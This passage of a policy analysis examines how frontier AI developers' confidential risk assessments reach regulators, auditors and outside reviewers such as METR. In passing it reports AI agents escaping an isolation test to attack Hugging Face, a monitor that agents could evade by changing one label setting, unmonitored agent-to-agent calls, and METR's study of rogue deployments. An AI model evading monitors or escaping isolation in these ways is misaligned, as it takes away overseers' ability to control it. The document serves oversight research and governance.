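| Charnock and colleagues: governance | General policies, such as prohibited uses and how staff can raise concerns | Which employees have access; details of audits |
| Maheshwari and colleagues: insider threats | Little or nothing | The indicators for this threat |
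| Maheshwari and colleagues: the other threat | A summary of the indicators | The full report |

Under all the proposals, information about who can use the most powerful models would mostly stay confidential. Charnock and colleagues note that this information helps outsiders judge how concentrated control over powerful systems is, which is a reason to publish at least part of it. If three executives could use a model without anyone logging their requests, they would have a strong incentive to call that a security matter, even though the public would have a strong interest in knowing it. A company could publish roughly how many people have access and whether it logs what they do, and give their names and the weaknesses of the logging system only to the regulator.

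Both proposals are unfinished. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will decide which items to publish until researchers know more about the risks of disclosure, and they do not estimate the cost of producing the reports. They also mention that publishing information about governance could let a developer point to a rival's weaker practices as proof that its own are good enough. A regulator that receives the detailed versions from several companies can more easily reject that argument, because it can compare each company's practices with what the risk requires.

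## Which government body should receive the assessment?

Most proposals for keeping details from the public rely on a government body reading them instead. The bodies that now receive summaries of assessments or test the models range from state disaster agencies to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive American ones. Few can both understand a detailed risk assessment and act on it.

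### Four conditions for a recipient

In 2024 an order by President Biden, since rescinded, required developers to give the federal government the results of certain safety tests. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a broader reporting system and set four conditions for the government body that receives the reports. The body should be able to protect sensitive information, have staff who understand that information, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and have reason to act impartially.

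After reading a report, the recipient would also consult specialists elsewhere in government, ask the developer for more information, request or run further tests, and recommend changes to the rules. Kolt and colleagues called this combination of abilities a new "muscle" for governments to grow.

Kolt and his co-authors thought that different bodies might be best placed to receive different kinds of information, such as a cybersecurity agency for evidence about hacking and a biosecurity agency for evidence about pathogens. Only governments would receive details of training runs. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts, and to other developers if they submitted reports too. Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors were employed, so at least some people inside a leading developer considered this much disclosure practical.

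The American bodies they named were all federal, including the AI safety institute in the Commerce Department, the White House science office and the Federal Trade Commission. Two years later, no federal body has a legal right to developers' risk assessments, and the only American bodies that receive summaries by law are state agencies.

### Emergency agencies, a financial regulator and attorneys general

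The emergency agencies of California and Illinois know how to prepare for events that kill many people. If they read in a summary that a model could soon help someone release a pathogen, they would know which hospitals and laboratories to alert. Judging whether the developer had tested properly for that danger takes a different skill. Illinois has a small advantage because its agency also regulates radioactive materials, which gives it experience with technical safety work. Still, Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, wrote in a brief that it expects the agency to have to build new regulatory capacity for AI.

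Neither agency can do much by itself about an alarming or nearly empty summary. California's reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports and lets it accept equivalent federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's. The section does not let the office question a developer about a summary, demand a longer document or order a test. If the office suspects a violation, it must rely on the attorney general to sue. Both agencies also answer to their governors, who may want AI companies to invest in the state.

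New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, so its staff are used to examining companies and handling their confidential information. Since 2017 it has required financial companies to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, the same deadline frontier developers will face for safety incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine calls its authority over those developers broad because it can write and enforce rules.

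Under *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate's print of the 2026 amendment, the department's AI office can act directly against a large developer that operates without filing a disclosure statement, files a false one or does not pay its fees. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and three contacts for officials, but contains nothing about risk. If a risk document is missing or misleading, the attorney general must instead go to court. Developers have until 1 January 2027 to register on a portal that the state opened on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

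Large frontier developers share the cost of the New York office through fees. Regulators that depend on an industry's money can become reluctant to offend it, but these fees are compulsory, so a company cannot punish a critical report by paying less. The fees also make the office less dependent on the legislature's annual budget.

The department's main weakness is probably technical, since an examiner who understands credit risk may know nothing about weapons filters. New York has begun to address this. A new state-backed centre at Binghamton University will test AI systems independently and train researchers, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Chip Dispatch puts the centre's funding at $55 million. A proposed follow-up to the RAISE Act would also give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies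 develop models and require audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

Attorneys general, by contrast, can investigate, sue and obtain documents that a company would prefer to withhold. Voters elect them in all three states, so a governor cannot dismiss them. But fear of lawsuits already discourages candour, and a developer might write a more guarded assessment if the attorney general were the first to read it. That is a reason to involve the attorney general only when another agency suspects a violation.

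### The EU AI Office and the testing institutes

Of the recipients compared here, the European Commission's AI Office is the only one that has a legal right to most of the underlying analysis and the power to both test a released model and punish the company. But its evaluation unit is small. The Commission is also a political institution that wants to attract AI investment and has to deal with the American government, so the Office is less protected from political pressure than from company pressure.

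Government testing institutes have the technical staff to assess models but lack the legal powers to act on what they find. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). CAISI can tell a developer that its filter failed, but it cannot make the developer fix it or delay a release.

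The UK AI Security Institute is in much the same position. It is part of the government's science and technology department, and its testers have found ways past leading developers' filters, but only because the companies let them try. *Guardrails for growth*, a UK parliamentary report of November 2026, discusses both safety evidence before release and the missing statutory powers. If developers had to submit their evidence before release, the institute could compare it with its own results and ask about any difference. Unless the request has legal force, a developer can decline or hand over the material too late for anyone to use.

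Under voluntary access, a developer that expects help rather than a fine may show testers an embarrassing weakness early. But the least careful developer can stay out, and its models may be the ones that most need testing.

### The federal framework and the NSA

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the leading role to the NSA. Its director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough of cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can request this decision while a model is still in development. They can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval.

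The NSA has great expertise in hacking and long experience keeping secrets, but it is less clearly qualified to assess biological weapons risks or models that evade their developers' control. The classified tests that the order calls for measure only cyber capabilities. The agency also has an unusual conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones. A model that is alarmingly good at finding software flaws is therefore also useful to the agency. In August, its deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

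The order covers access to models and does not mention developers' own risk assessments. Federal testers may discover that a model can write a working attack, but the order doesn't entitle them to learn how the company uses that model internally or why it trusts its monitoring. The state agencies receive a summary of the company's reasoning about internal use but have no model to test it against. The AI Office has a legal right to both the model and the company's reasoning for released models, but no American body does.

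Outsiders know little about how the federal arrangement works. The government finished its framework for testing AI models by its deadline at the start of August, after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. Even so, officials planned to show it only to the participating companies, leaving other companies, researchers and US allies unsure what it contains, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had still not published it on 10 September. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that, judging by leaks, the framework neglects many of the main safety concerns.

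The risk that companies will game the tests is a good reason to classify them, but not the testing procedure. A company could not game a test by learning how long the government keeps a model, which agencies see the results or what happens when a model crosses the threshold. The public would need those facts to judge whether anyone acts on what the testers find.

CAISI has also become less open. The government's web page on the May agreements disappeared later that month without explanation, according to a Reuters story in ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, then told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations, citing national security, according to Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. If that account is right, one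 official could stop the government's main civilian testers from publishing their findings without any change in the law.

*Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported in July that technology companies and policy groups were also worried about their own government's lack of transparency, and that civilian and intelligence agencies seemed to be coordinating poorly. A developer in that position may not know which agency's view of its model counts.

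The arrangement may change again. In July the administration was considering an independent watchdog that would vet models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The watchdog would resemble FINRA, a private body, supervised by a government agency, that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and fines them. A similar body for AI could pay salaries that attract experts and would have more power than CAISI. But brokers fund FINRA and help govern it, and an AI version could have only a handful of large members, each with a strong interest in lenient rules.

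In October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. While the task force was working out the government's relationship with developers, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose to Washington how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The proposal would give a federal body some of the information about internal use that now goes only to the states. Because an intelligence chief leads it, the task force seems more likely to favour confidential reports than public ones.

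A federal rule could also replace the state ones. An order of December 2025 told the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone services, to consider a reporting and disclosure standard that would override state laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, noted that the commission had never regulated AI developers in this way and probably lacks the authority, so Congress is the more likely route. A bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state laws, according to Pillsbury (2026). The state laws might still shape what replaces them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that their core elements are already inspiring a possible federal bill.

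The table below compares the recipients. Some entries are inferences from each body's other work, since the state agencies have little record in AI so far.

| Recipient | Technical expertise | Power to act | Ability to keep secrets | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency agencies (California, Illinois) | Strong on disasters, untested on AI | Can review reports, but the attorney general must sue | Need-to-know rules and a public-records exemption | Answer to the governor |
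| Financial regulator (New York) | Strong on supervising companies, untested on AI | Can write rules; the attorney general sues over most violations | Long practice with confidential business records | Answers to the governor; developers pay its costs |
| State attorneys general | Strong on law, limited on AI | Can investigate and sue | Documents may become evidence in court | Elected, so independent of the governor but not of politics |
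| EU AI Office | Specialist staff, but few of them | Can demand documents, test models, restrict sales and impose fines | The AI Act's confidentiality rules | Part of the Commission, which also wants AI investment |
| CAISI | Strong on testing | None without the developer's consent | Confidential testing agreements | Part of the Commerce Department; the White House can stop its publications |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strong on testing | None without the developer's consent | Confidential testing agreements | Part of a department that also promotes the industry |
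| NSA | Strong on hacking, less so on other risks | Decides which models the framework covers, but access is voluntary | Very strong | May want to use the abilities it assesses |

### What one agency may pass to another

An agency that lacks expertise can partly make up for it by sharing the assessment with one that has it. New York's law gives the office discretion to pass incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments to other government bodies, taking into account factors such as an incident's severity, whether the risk continues and whether agencies need to coordinate. The office must consider sending them to the attorney general. It may weigh the danger to trade secrets or security before sending anything.

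California's transmission clause is narrower. It lets the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it does not mention the internal-use summaries. The Illinois General Assembly used nearly the same list of recipients for incident reports and also left out the summaries.

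A court might read this silence as a ban on sharing the summaries, because the legislatures listed what the agencies may send and left the summaries out. But the need-to-know rules limit who may read the summaries without requiring every reader to work for the agency that received them. In Illinois, the attorney general must also help protect reports on internal use, which would make little sense if that office never saw any. A cautious official would probably still refuse to share a summary until someone settled the question.

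Suppose a developer reports in a summary to a California office that an internal model has become much better at finding flaws in power-grid software. If someone later attacked the grid, the office would clearly have permission to tell federal officials about the attack. It has no equally clear permission to send them the summary before any attack, when it could serve as a warning.

Even New York's clause protects shared documents only under New York law. It exempts anything the office sends to another government body from the state's own public-records law, but New York cannot exempt a document from federal records law or another state's. If the office sent a copy to Ohio, Ohio's rules would determine whether it stayed secret.

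In the Lawfare article *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulation. The article begins with the July attack on Hugging Face, in which most of the OpenAI agents were copies of an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other during a test, but they found a way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. Officials in most states would have had no advance information about such a model, since only a few states require any report on internal use.

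Financial regulators already share records this way. For example, states use the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System to license mortgage lenders and other financial companies. Under federal law, confidential information stays confidential when regulators share it through that system. Applying the same protection to AI reports would close the gap in New York's exemption. But the law protects sharing among officials who oversee financial services, so it would not clearly cover a disaster agency or a document about weapons filters.

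Using an existing platform would save the states from building their own secure channel, and New York's department already works with other financial regulators. But the benefits would be uneven. California and Illinois will already have summaries from the same developers, so they would mainly gain a way to check whether a company had told all three states the same thing. The other states would gain more, but most have no AI law to enforce and perhaps nobody to read the reports. California and Illinois might also be unable to contribute their own summaries without an amendment.

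### "Trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) greatly influenced the California and New York laws. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter AI safety bill. The report recommends an approach it calls "trust but verify", but does not endorse any particular law.

The report argues that because developers understand their models better than officials do, the state should draw on that expertise by requiring companies to publish information according to clear standards. But companies also have an interest in giving reassuring answers. Based on case studies of consumer products and energy, the report recommends strong independent checks on safety claims and risk assessments. It suggests outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm, so that no single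 agency has to do all the checking.

In November 2026, a Carnegie Endowment group that included some of the same people examined how to put this into practice in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). The group describes SB 53 as a law that relies on developers to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and that empowers government bodies to verify developers' claims. They argue that the law's main value is to generate evidence, because legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and acting too late if they wait.

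SB 53 gives California officials no right to read the full assessment or test a model, so at present the state must rely largely on trust and can verify little of what developers report.

Ziosi and colleagues partly concede this when they discuss what California still needs. The state will have to strengthen the network of people and organisations able to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow very quickly. It must also decide soon how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and how to sort incoming incident reports by urgency. Sorting them will require staff who can recognise which reports need immediate attention.

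Expert readers are hard to find, as the careers of the people behind the Carnegie report illustrate. One of its writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, so the state is recruiting people who know the field. Another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has moved to OpenAI. Governments have to hire expert readers from the same small group of people as the companies that submit the assessments, and some of those readers will later want jobs at the companies.

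### One recipient or several?

Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each agency has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five agencies leaks is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. No agency can reduce its chance to zero. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and many other organisations in 2017, used a hacking tool that had leaked from the NSA.

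If five agencies instead each receive a different fifth of the analysis, the chance of at least one leak in a year is still about 10%, but each leak exposes only a fifth of the document. The expected exposure is therefore 5 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 2% of the document a year, the same as for a single recipient that holds all of it. This supports Kolt and colleagues' idea of sending each subject to its own specialists. Dividing the document works less well if one part is far more dangerous than the rest, such as a working way around a biological-weapons filter. That part should go to as few people as possible.

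Dividing the assessment among agencies also limits what each one can notice. METR could see that one of Anthropic's ratings rested mainly on the model's limited abilities because it had read the sections on abilities, alignment and safeguards together. A cybersecurity agency with only the cyber chapter could not have noticed this, so at least one body needs the whole document.

Several agencies may also notice more than one would. If each of three agencies has a 30% chance of spotting a serious flaw, and they work independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. But if all three receive only a two-page summary, and the developer left the flaw out of it, the chance is close to zero, so sending a summary to more agencies is a poor substitute for sending the full analysis to one.

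On the three states' default schedules, a large developer will send 12 internal-use summaries a year, four to each state, probably with much the same content. This adds little work for the company if it can reuse the text. It adds more for the states, because each needs its own specialists to read the same document, and such specialists are scarce. The states could instead pay for one shared team of specialists while each kept its own power to act.

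All three laws already try to reduce duplication by letting developers meet some state duties through equivalent federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. In each law, this option covers incident reports but not the summaries. New York also requires developers that use it to send the state a copy of whatever they report to the federal government. The option has little use yet because the June order sets up voluntary testing and does not require developers to report incidents.

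The risk of political interference is a better reason than extra scrutiny for sending the assessment to several bodies. If CAISI had been the only body with information about a dangerous model, the instruction to stop publishing could have kept its findings from everyone outside the federal government. A governor could put similar pressure on a state agency. One official would find it much harder to suppress a document that a state regulator, a federal agency and the AI Office all hold.

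Giving a risk assessment to an agency with no staff qualified to evaluate it increases the risk of a leak and does almost nothing to improve the chance of finding a flaw. The public may also mistake the agency's silence for approval. Even the European Medicines Agency, which employed people who could have evaluated the missing oseltamivir reports, apparently never asked for them.

An agency can gain expertise more easily than legal authority. A regulator can hire testers, borrow them from an institute or send them one chapter of an assessment under a confidentiality agreement, but CAISI cannot give itself the power to demand a document. This is a reason to make a body with legal powers the main recipient and let it pass specific parts to specialists. New York's office comes closest to this in the United States, because it can write rules and share what it receives, and may be able to draw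 on the testers at Binghamton. For now it can share only summaries, because the law doesn't require developers to send it anything more.

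## How can analysis that stays confidential be checked?

When neither the public nor a government agency receives the full analysis, an outside reviewer can read it and report whether it supports the finding. Illinois will soon require developers to hire a reviewer, and a few developers have invited one voluntarily. The public has to rely on the reviewer's judgement, so it needs to know what the reviewer saw, which question they answered and who chose them.

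### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an auditor once a year. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

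The text published by the Illinois General Assembly entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. This seems to cover the full risk assessments behind the published summaries. None of the three state laws entitles an official to read those full assessments.

The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make sense for a description of a working attack on a weapons filter. But an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare a long assessment with the company's logs, and will leave no notes for others to use in rechecking the work.

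Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Those officials may also ask to see the report, but only "with redactions", which adds little to the copy they already have. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the first results could arrive well after January 2028.

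The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the act, which sets the rules for frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The audit report must describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given the responsible senior staff enough authority. The report does not have to address whether the developer's models are safe or whether a finding of low risk is correct.

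Auditing a developer against its own framework rewards developers for promising little. Suppose Company A promises to test every filter before release but doesn't say how many attacks it will try, and then attacks its weapons filter only 20 times. The auditor can report full compliance, although the tests are consistent with a filter that lets through one attack in seven. If Company B promises 300 attacks and makes only 250, the auditor may have to report a deviation, although Company B has far better evidence that its filter works.

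Auditors do have one way to examine the analysis itself, rather than just check that the right documents exist. Section 10 also contains the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor can check compliance with that ban only by comparing what the company published with its analysis. If Company A had called its filter "highly reliable", the auditor could ask whether 20 attempts justified the phrase. Because the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, the auditor would judge whether the claim was defensible, not whether it was true.

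It is uncertain how thoroughly auditors will check developers' work. The act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has yet established such standards for frontier AI risk. A federal rule could eventually set a stricter test. Illinois lets developers comply through an equivalent federal standard only if that standard requires independent audits of their "assessment of catastrophic risks". Such an audit would come closer to checking the finding itself than Illinois's own audit does.

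A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. An unfavorable audit carries no penalty by itself, but it could give the attorney general grounds to sue a company for violating its own framework, unless the company had redacted the relevant passage. Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit requirement leaves Illinois's act more exposed to a federal challenge than other states' AI safety laws.

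### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out a review of the findings in its Risk Report. The reviewer assesses whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, and whether any of its key claims are wrong. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

Anthropic has to commission this review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted, meaning that public readers could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

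Anthropic decides whether a model has reached the capability threshold, and METR's disagreement with the company in November over an early warning threshold shows that such decisions are open to dispute. Management has less control over the test for redactions, because the chief executive, the safety officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. According to Anthropic's (2026) change log, since April 2026 the Trust can also request a review of any Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewer.

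Once a review begins, the reviewer receives a version with almost no redactions. Anthropic may remove only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to preserve its legal rights, so material that is merely sensitive stays in. The reviewer also judges whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable and whether any of them bear on its disagreements with Anthropic. The reviewer may not reveal confidential information but may publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

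The policy calls for public comments within 30 days, which may be too short for a thorough review. METR's *Updates* page dates the two reviews of the August report to 20 October and 5 November, at least seven weeks after the report came out, though METR may not have spent all that time on them.

The company's staff can also check the analysis. Anthropic promises to give the final, unredacted report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted one to everyone with regular clearance. Employees may know whether a safeguard described in the report is actually running, which is hard for an outsider to establish. They can report violations of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. However, the public learns nothing unless an employee speaks up, and employees can miss problems, as the eleven-month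 gap in the biological-weapons filters suggests.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. Like the Illinois audit, this check covers compliance and does not evaluate the risk findings.

All these promises are voluntary. The board can change them after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. One of them strengthened external review by giving the Trust its new powers, but a future version could weaken it.

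### What other developers have promised

Other developers' written commitments are vaguer. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to work with third parties to evaluate its models "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind's statement that it uses external evaluations in its risk assessments "as appropriate". Both let the company decide when to use outside evaluators. They also concern tests of the model, which an evaluator can run without seeing the company's analysis of its risks.

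The companies' leaders have since gone further. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators continuously and giving them desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised independent evaluators access like that of employees, while Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support.

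Access of this kind can expose problems that the author of an assessment doesn't know about. When a METR employee attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems in March 2026, he found that one monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An agent could escape monitoring by changing a single setting that controlled the label. Another bug left some agents' calls to other agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours after METR reported it. A reviewer who only read a report, even an unredacted one, would probably have missed both flaws.

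The value of an outside review depends more on the terms of access than on a company's promise to allow one. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. In October METR reported that, in a later exercise, one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

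### METR's report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* shows what a reviewer can learn when several companies take part, and what it may have to concede. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also answered a detailed questionnaire about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and then wrote the public report after each company had decided which of its non-public information METR could reveal.

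METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to detect and stop it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the exercise as the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risk from AI development. That is plausible given METR's access, but METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

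The public report opens by stating that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, METR found "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Readers who trust METR therefore know that its conclusions do not depend on other evidence they can't see. METR would call a statement that disclosed important redactions "qualified", the term financial auditors use for an opinion with reservations.

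The statement does not cover every redaction. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Companies removed a number of interesting supporting details without any note in the text. Those details might have mattered to someone who wanted to know how well one company monitored its agents, rather than whether the industry faced a rogue deployment.

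METR also let each company withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. A company that disliked its private report could have left, so readers can't tell whether four companies started or five. Doctors who read only the published antidepressant trials likewise couldn't tell how many trials were missing.

METR acknowledges that it needs good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and the decisions METR made during it. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A commenter on METR's announcement concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

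The companies gave up an important power, the right to approve METR's public report. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed companies' approval to publish. This time it showed them a draft only as a courtesy, a week before publication, and made minor edits in response, for accuracy or to add information.

### How much a reviewer can publish

Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of publication for evaluators who work inside a company. Publishing more lets the public check more, but it may make companies less willing to take part.

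| Level of publication | What the public learns | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public information | Nothing, not even that a review took place | Exposes no secrets and makes companies most willing to take part | No public pressure on the company to fix problems |
| A statement that a review occurred | The company, the purpose and the dates | Some transparency at little risk to the company | No findings, and people may mistake participation for a good result |
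| A summary report | The scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Less work than a detailed report; common ratings could allow comparisons | Readers cannot check the evidence, and the two sides may dispute what to include |
| A detailed report | All of the above, with the methods, evidence and open questions | Readers can tell strong conclusions from tentative ones, and other developers can learn from the findings | More work, more redactions to negotiate and a greater risk of exposing weaknesses |

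Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The company would have a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, while the evaluator kept editorial control. The company would then publish which recommendations it accepted, how it would carry them out and why it rejected the others.

An agreement may also contain an exit clause, which lets the company block publication of the findings as long as the public still learns the purpose and dates of the review. The public may then get only those facts instead of a promised detailed report. Even those facts can be informative, because readers can ask why the findings are missing.

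Suppose that 10% of reviews find a serious problem, and that companies block 80% of those reviews and 5% of the rest. If readers know that a company has blocked a review, the chance that it found a serious problem is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 64%

If companies can withdraw silently, published reviews can make serious problems look rarer than they are. In an invented example where the true rate is 10%, only about 2% of the published reviews report a serious problem. Readers can't correct for withdrawals they don't know about, so a visible withdrawal is much better than the silent one that METR offered.

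Some findings may be too dangerous to publish but serious enough that the company shouldn't handle them alone. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators report these findings first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government agency. The agency would receive a largely unredacted account, so it could examine the evidence in those cases without reading every assessment. METR's public report on its March exercise describes no such procedure. Companies may resist such a procedure while participation is voluntary, because it would expose them to legal and regulatory action.

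### What the STREAM standard asks for

Developers can publish more about their tests so that outsiders have less to check confidentially. STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, has 28 criteria in six groups. The groups cover the threat, how the testers built and graded the test, how they drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. An assessor gives a report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

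Besides the basic details above, the standard asks for a sample question and answer, and for how often human graders agreed with one another. The developer should also state what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong and whether it decided this in advance. It should report any notable disagreements over what the results meant, and how much time staff had to interpret them before release, since readers would have less reason to trust a reassuring conclusion reached in under a day.

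A developer can withhold a dangerous detail and still meet a criterion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored published reports against the standard and accepted a third party's confirmation in place of details withheld for security reasons. An expert might confirm, for example, that the secret questions cover the steps the developer claims to test. This is a much smaller task than reviewing a whole risk assessment, and the public learns which fact the expert checked.

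Reed and colleagues examined the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. Two analysts generally scored each test independently, the three authors settled disagreements, and the companies could object. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so the comparison counts 23. Of these, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, but no single report met nearly that many.

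| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

None of the reports gave a sample question, fully described how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or specified what would disprove the conclusion. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, and some other companies published too little to score. The reports predate STREAM, so the scores are a baseline, not a measure of current practice.

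Two of the gaps changed what a reader would have concluded. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, which suggested no progress. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question. When the test's creators later used a harder format, in which the model had to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format probably hid the improvement. OpenAI could not have followed the creators' recommended format, which was published only after its report. But it could have warned readers that the format might affect the result.

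Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached expert level. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

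The first version of STREAM covers sets of test questions, but not attempts to break through safeguards or experiments on how much a model helps people carry out a task. It also measures what a report contains, not whether the contents are true, so a developer that invented its results could get full marks. A detailed report still helps a confidential reviewer, who can compare its claims about question counts, model versions and test conditions with the company's records.

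### Who chooses, pays and redacts

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and the act does not require the state to approve the choice. The ban on payment by results prevents the crudest kind of pressure, but the developer can still hire someone else the following year or look for a lenient auditor from the start. Suppose that five qualified auditors each have an independent 20% chance of approving a developer whose compliance is doubtful. If one is chosen at random, the chance of approval is 20%. If the developer can sound out all five first, the chance that at least one would approve it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

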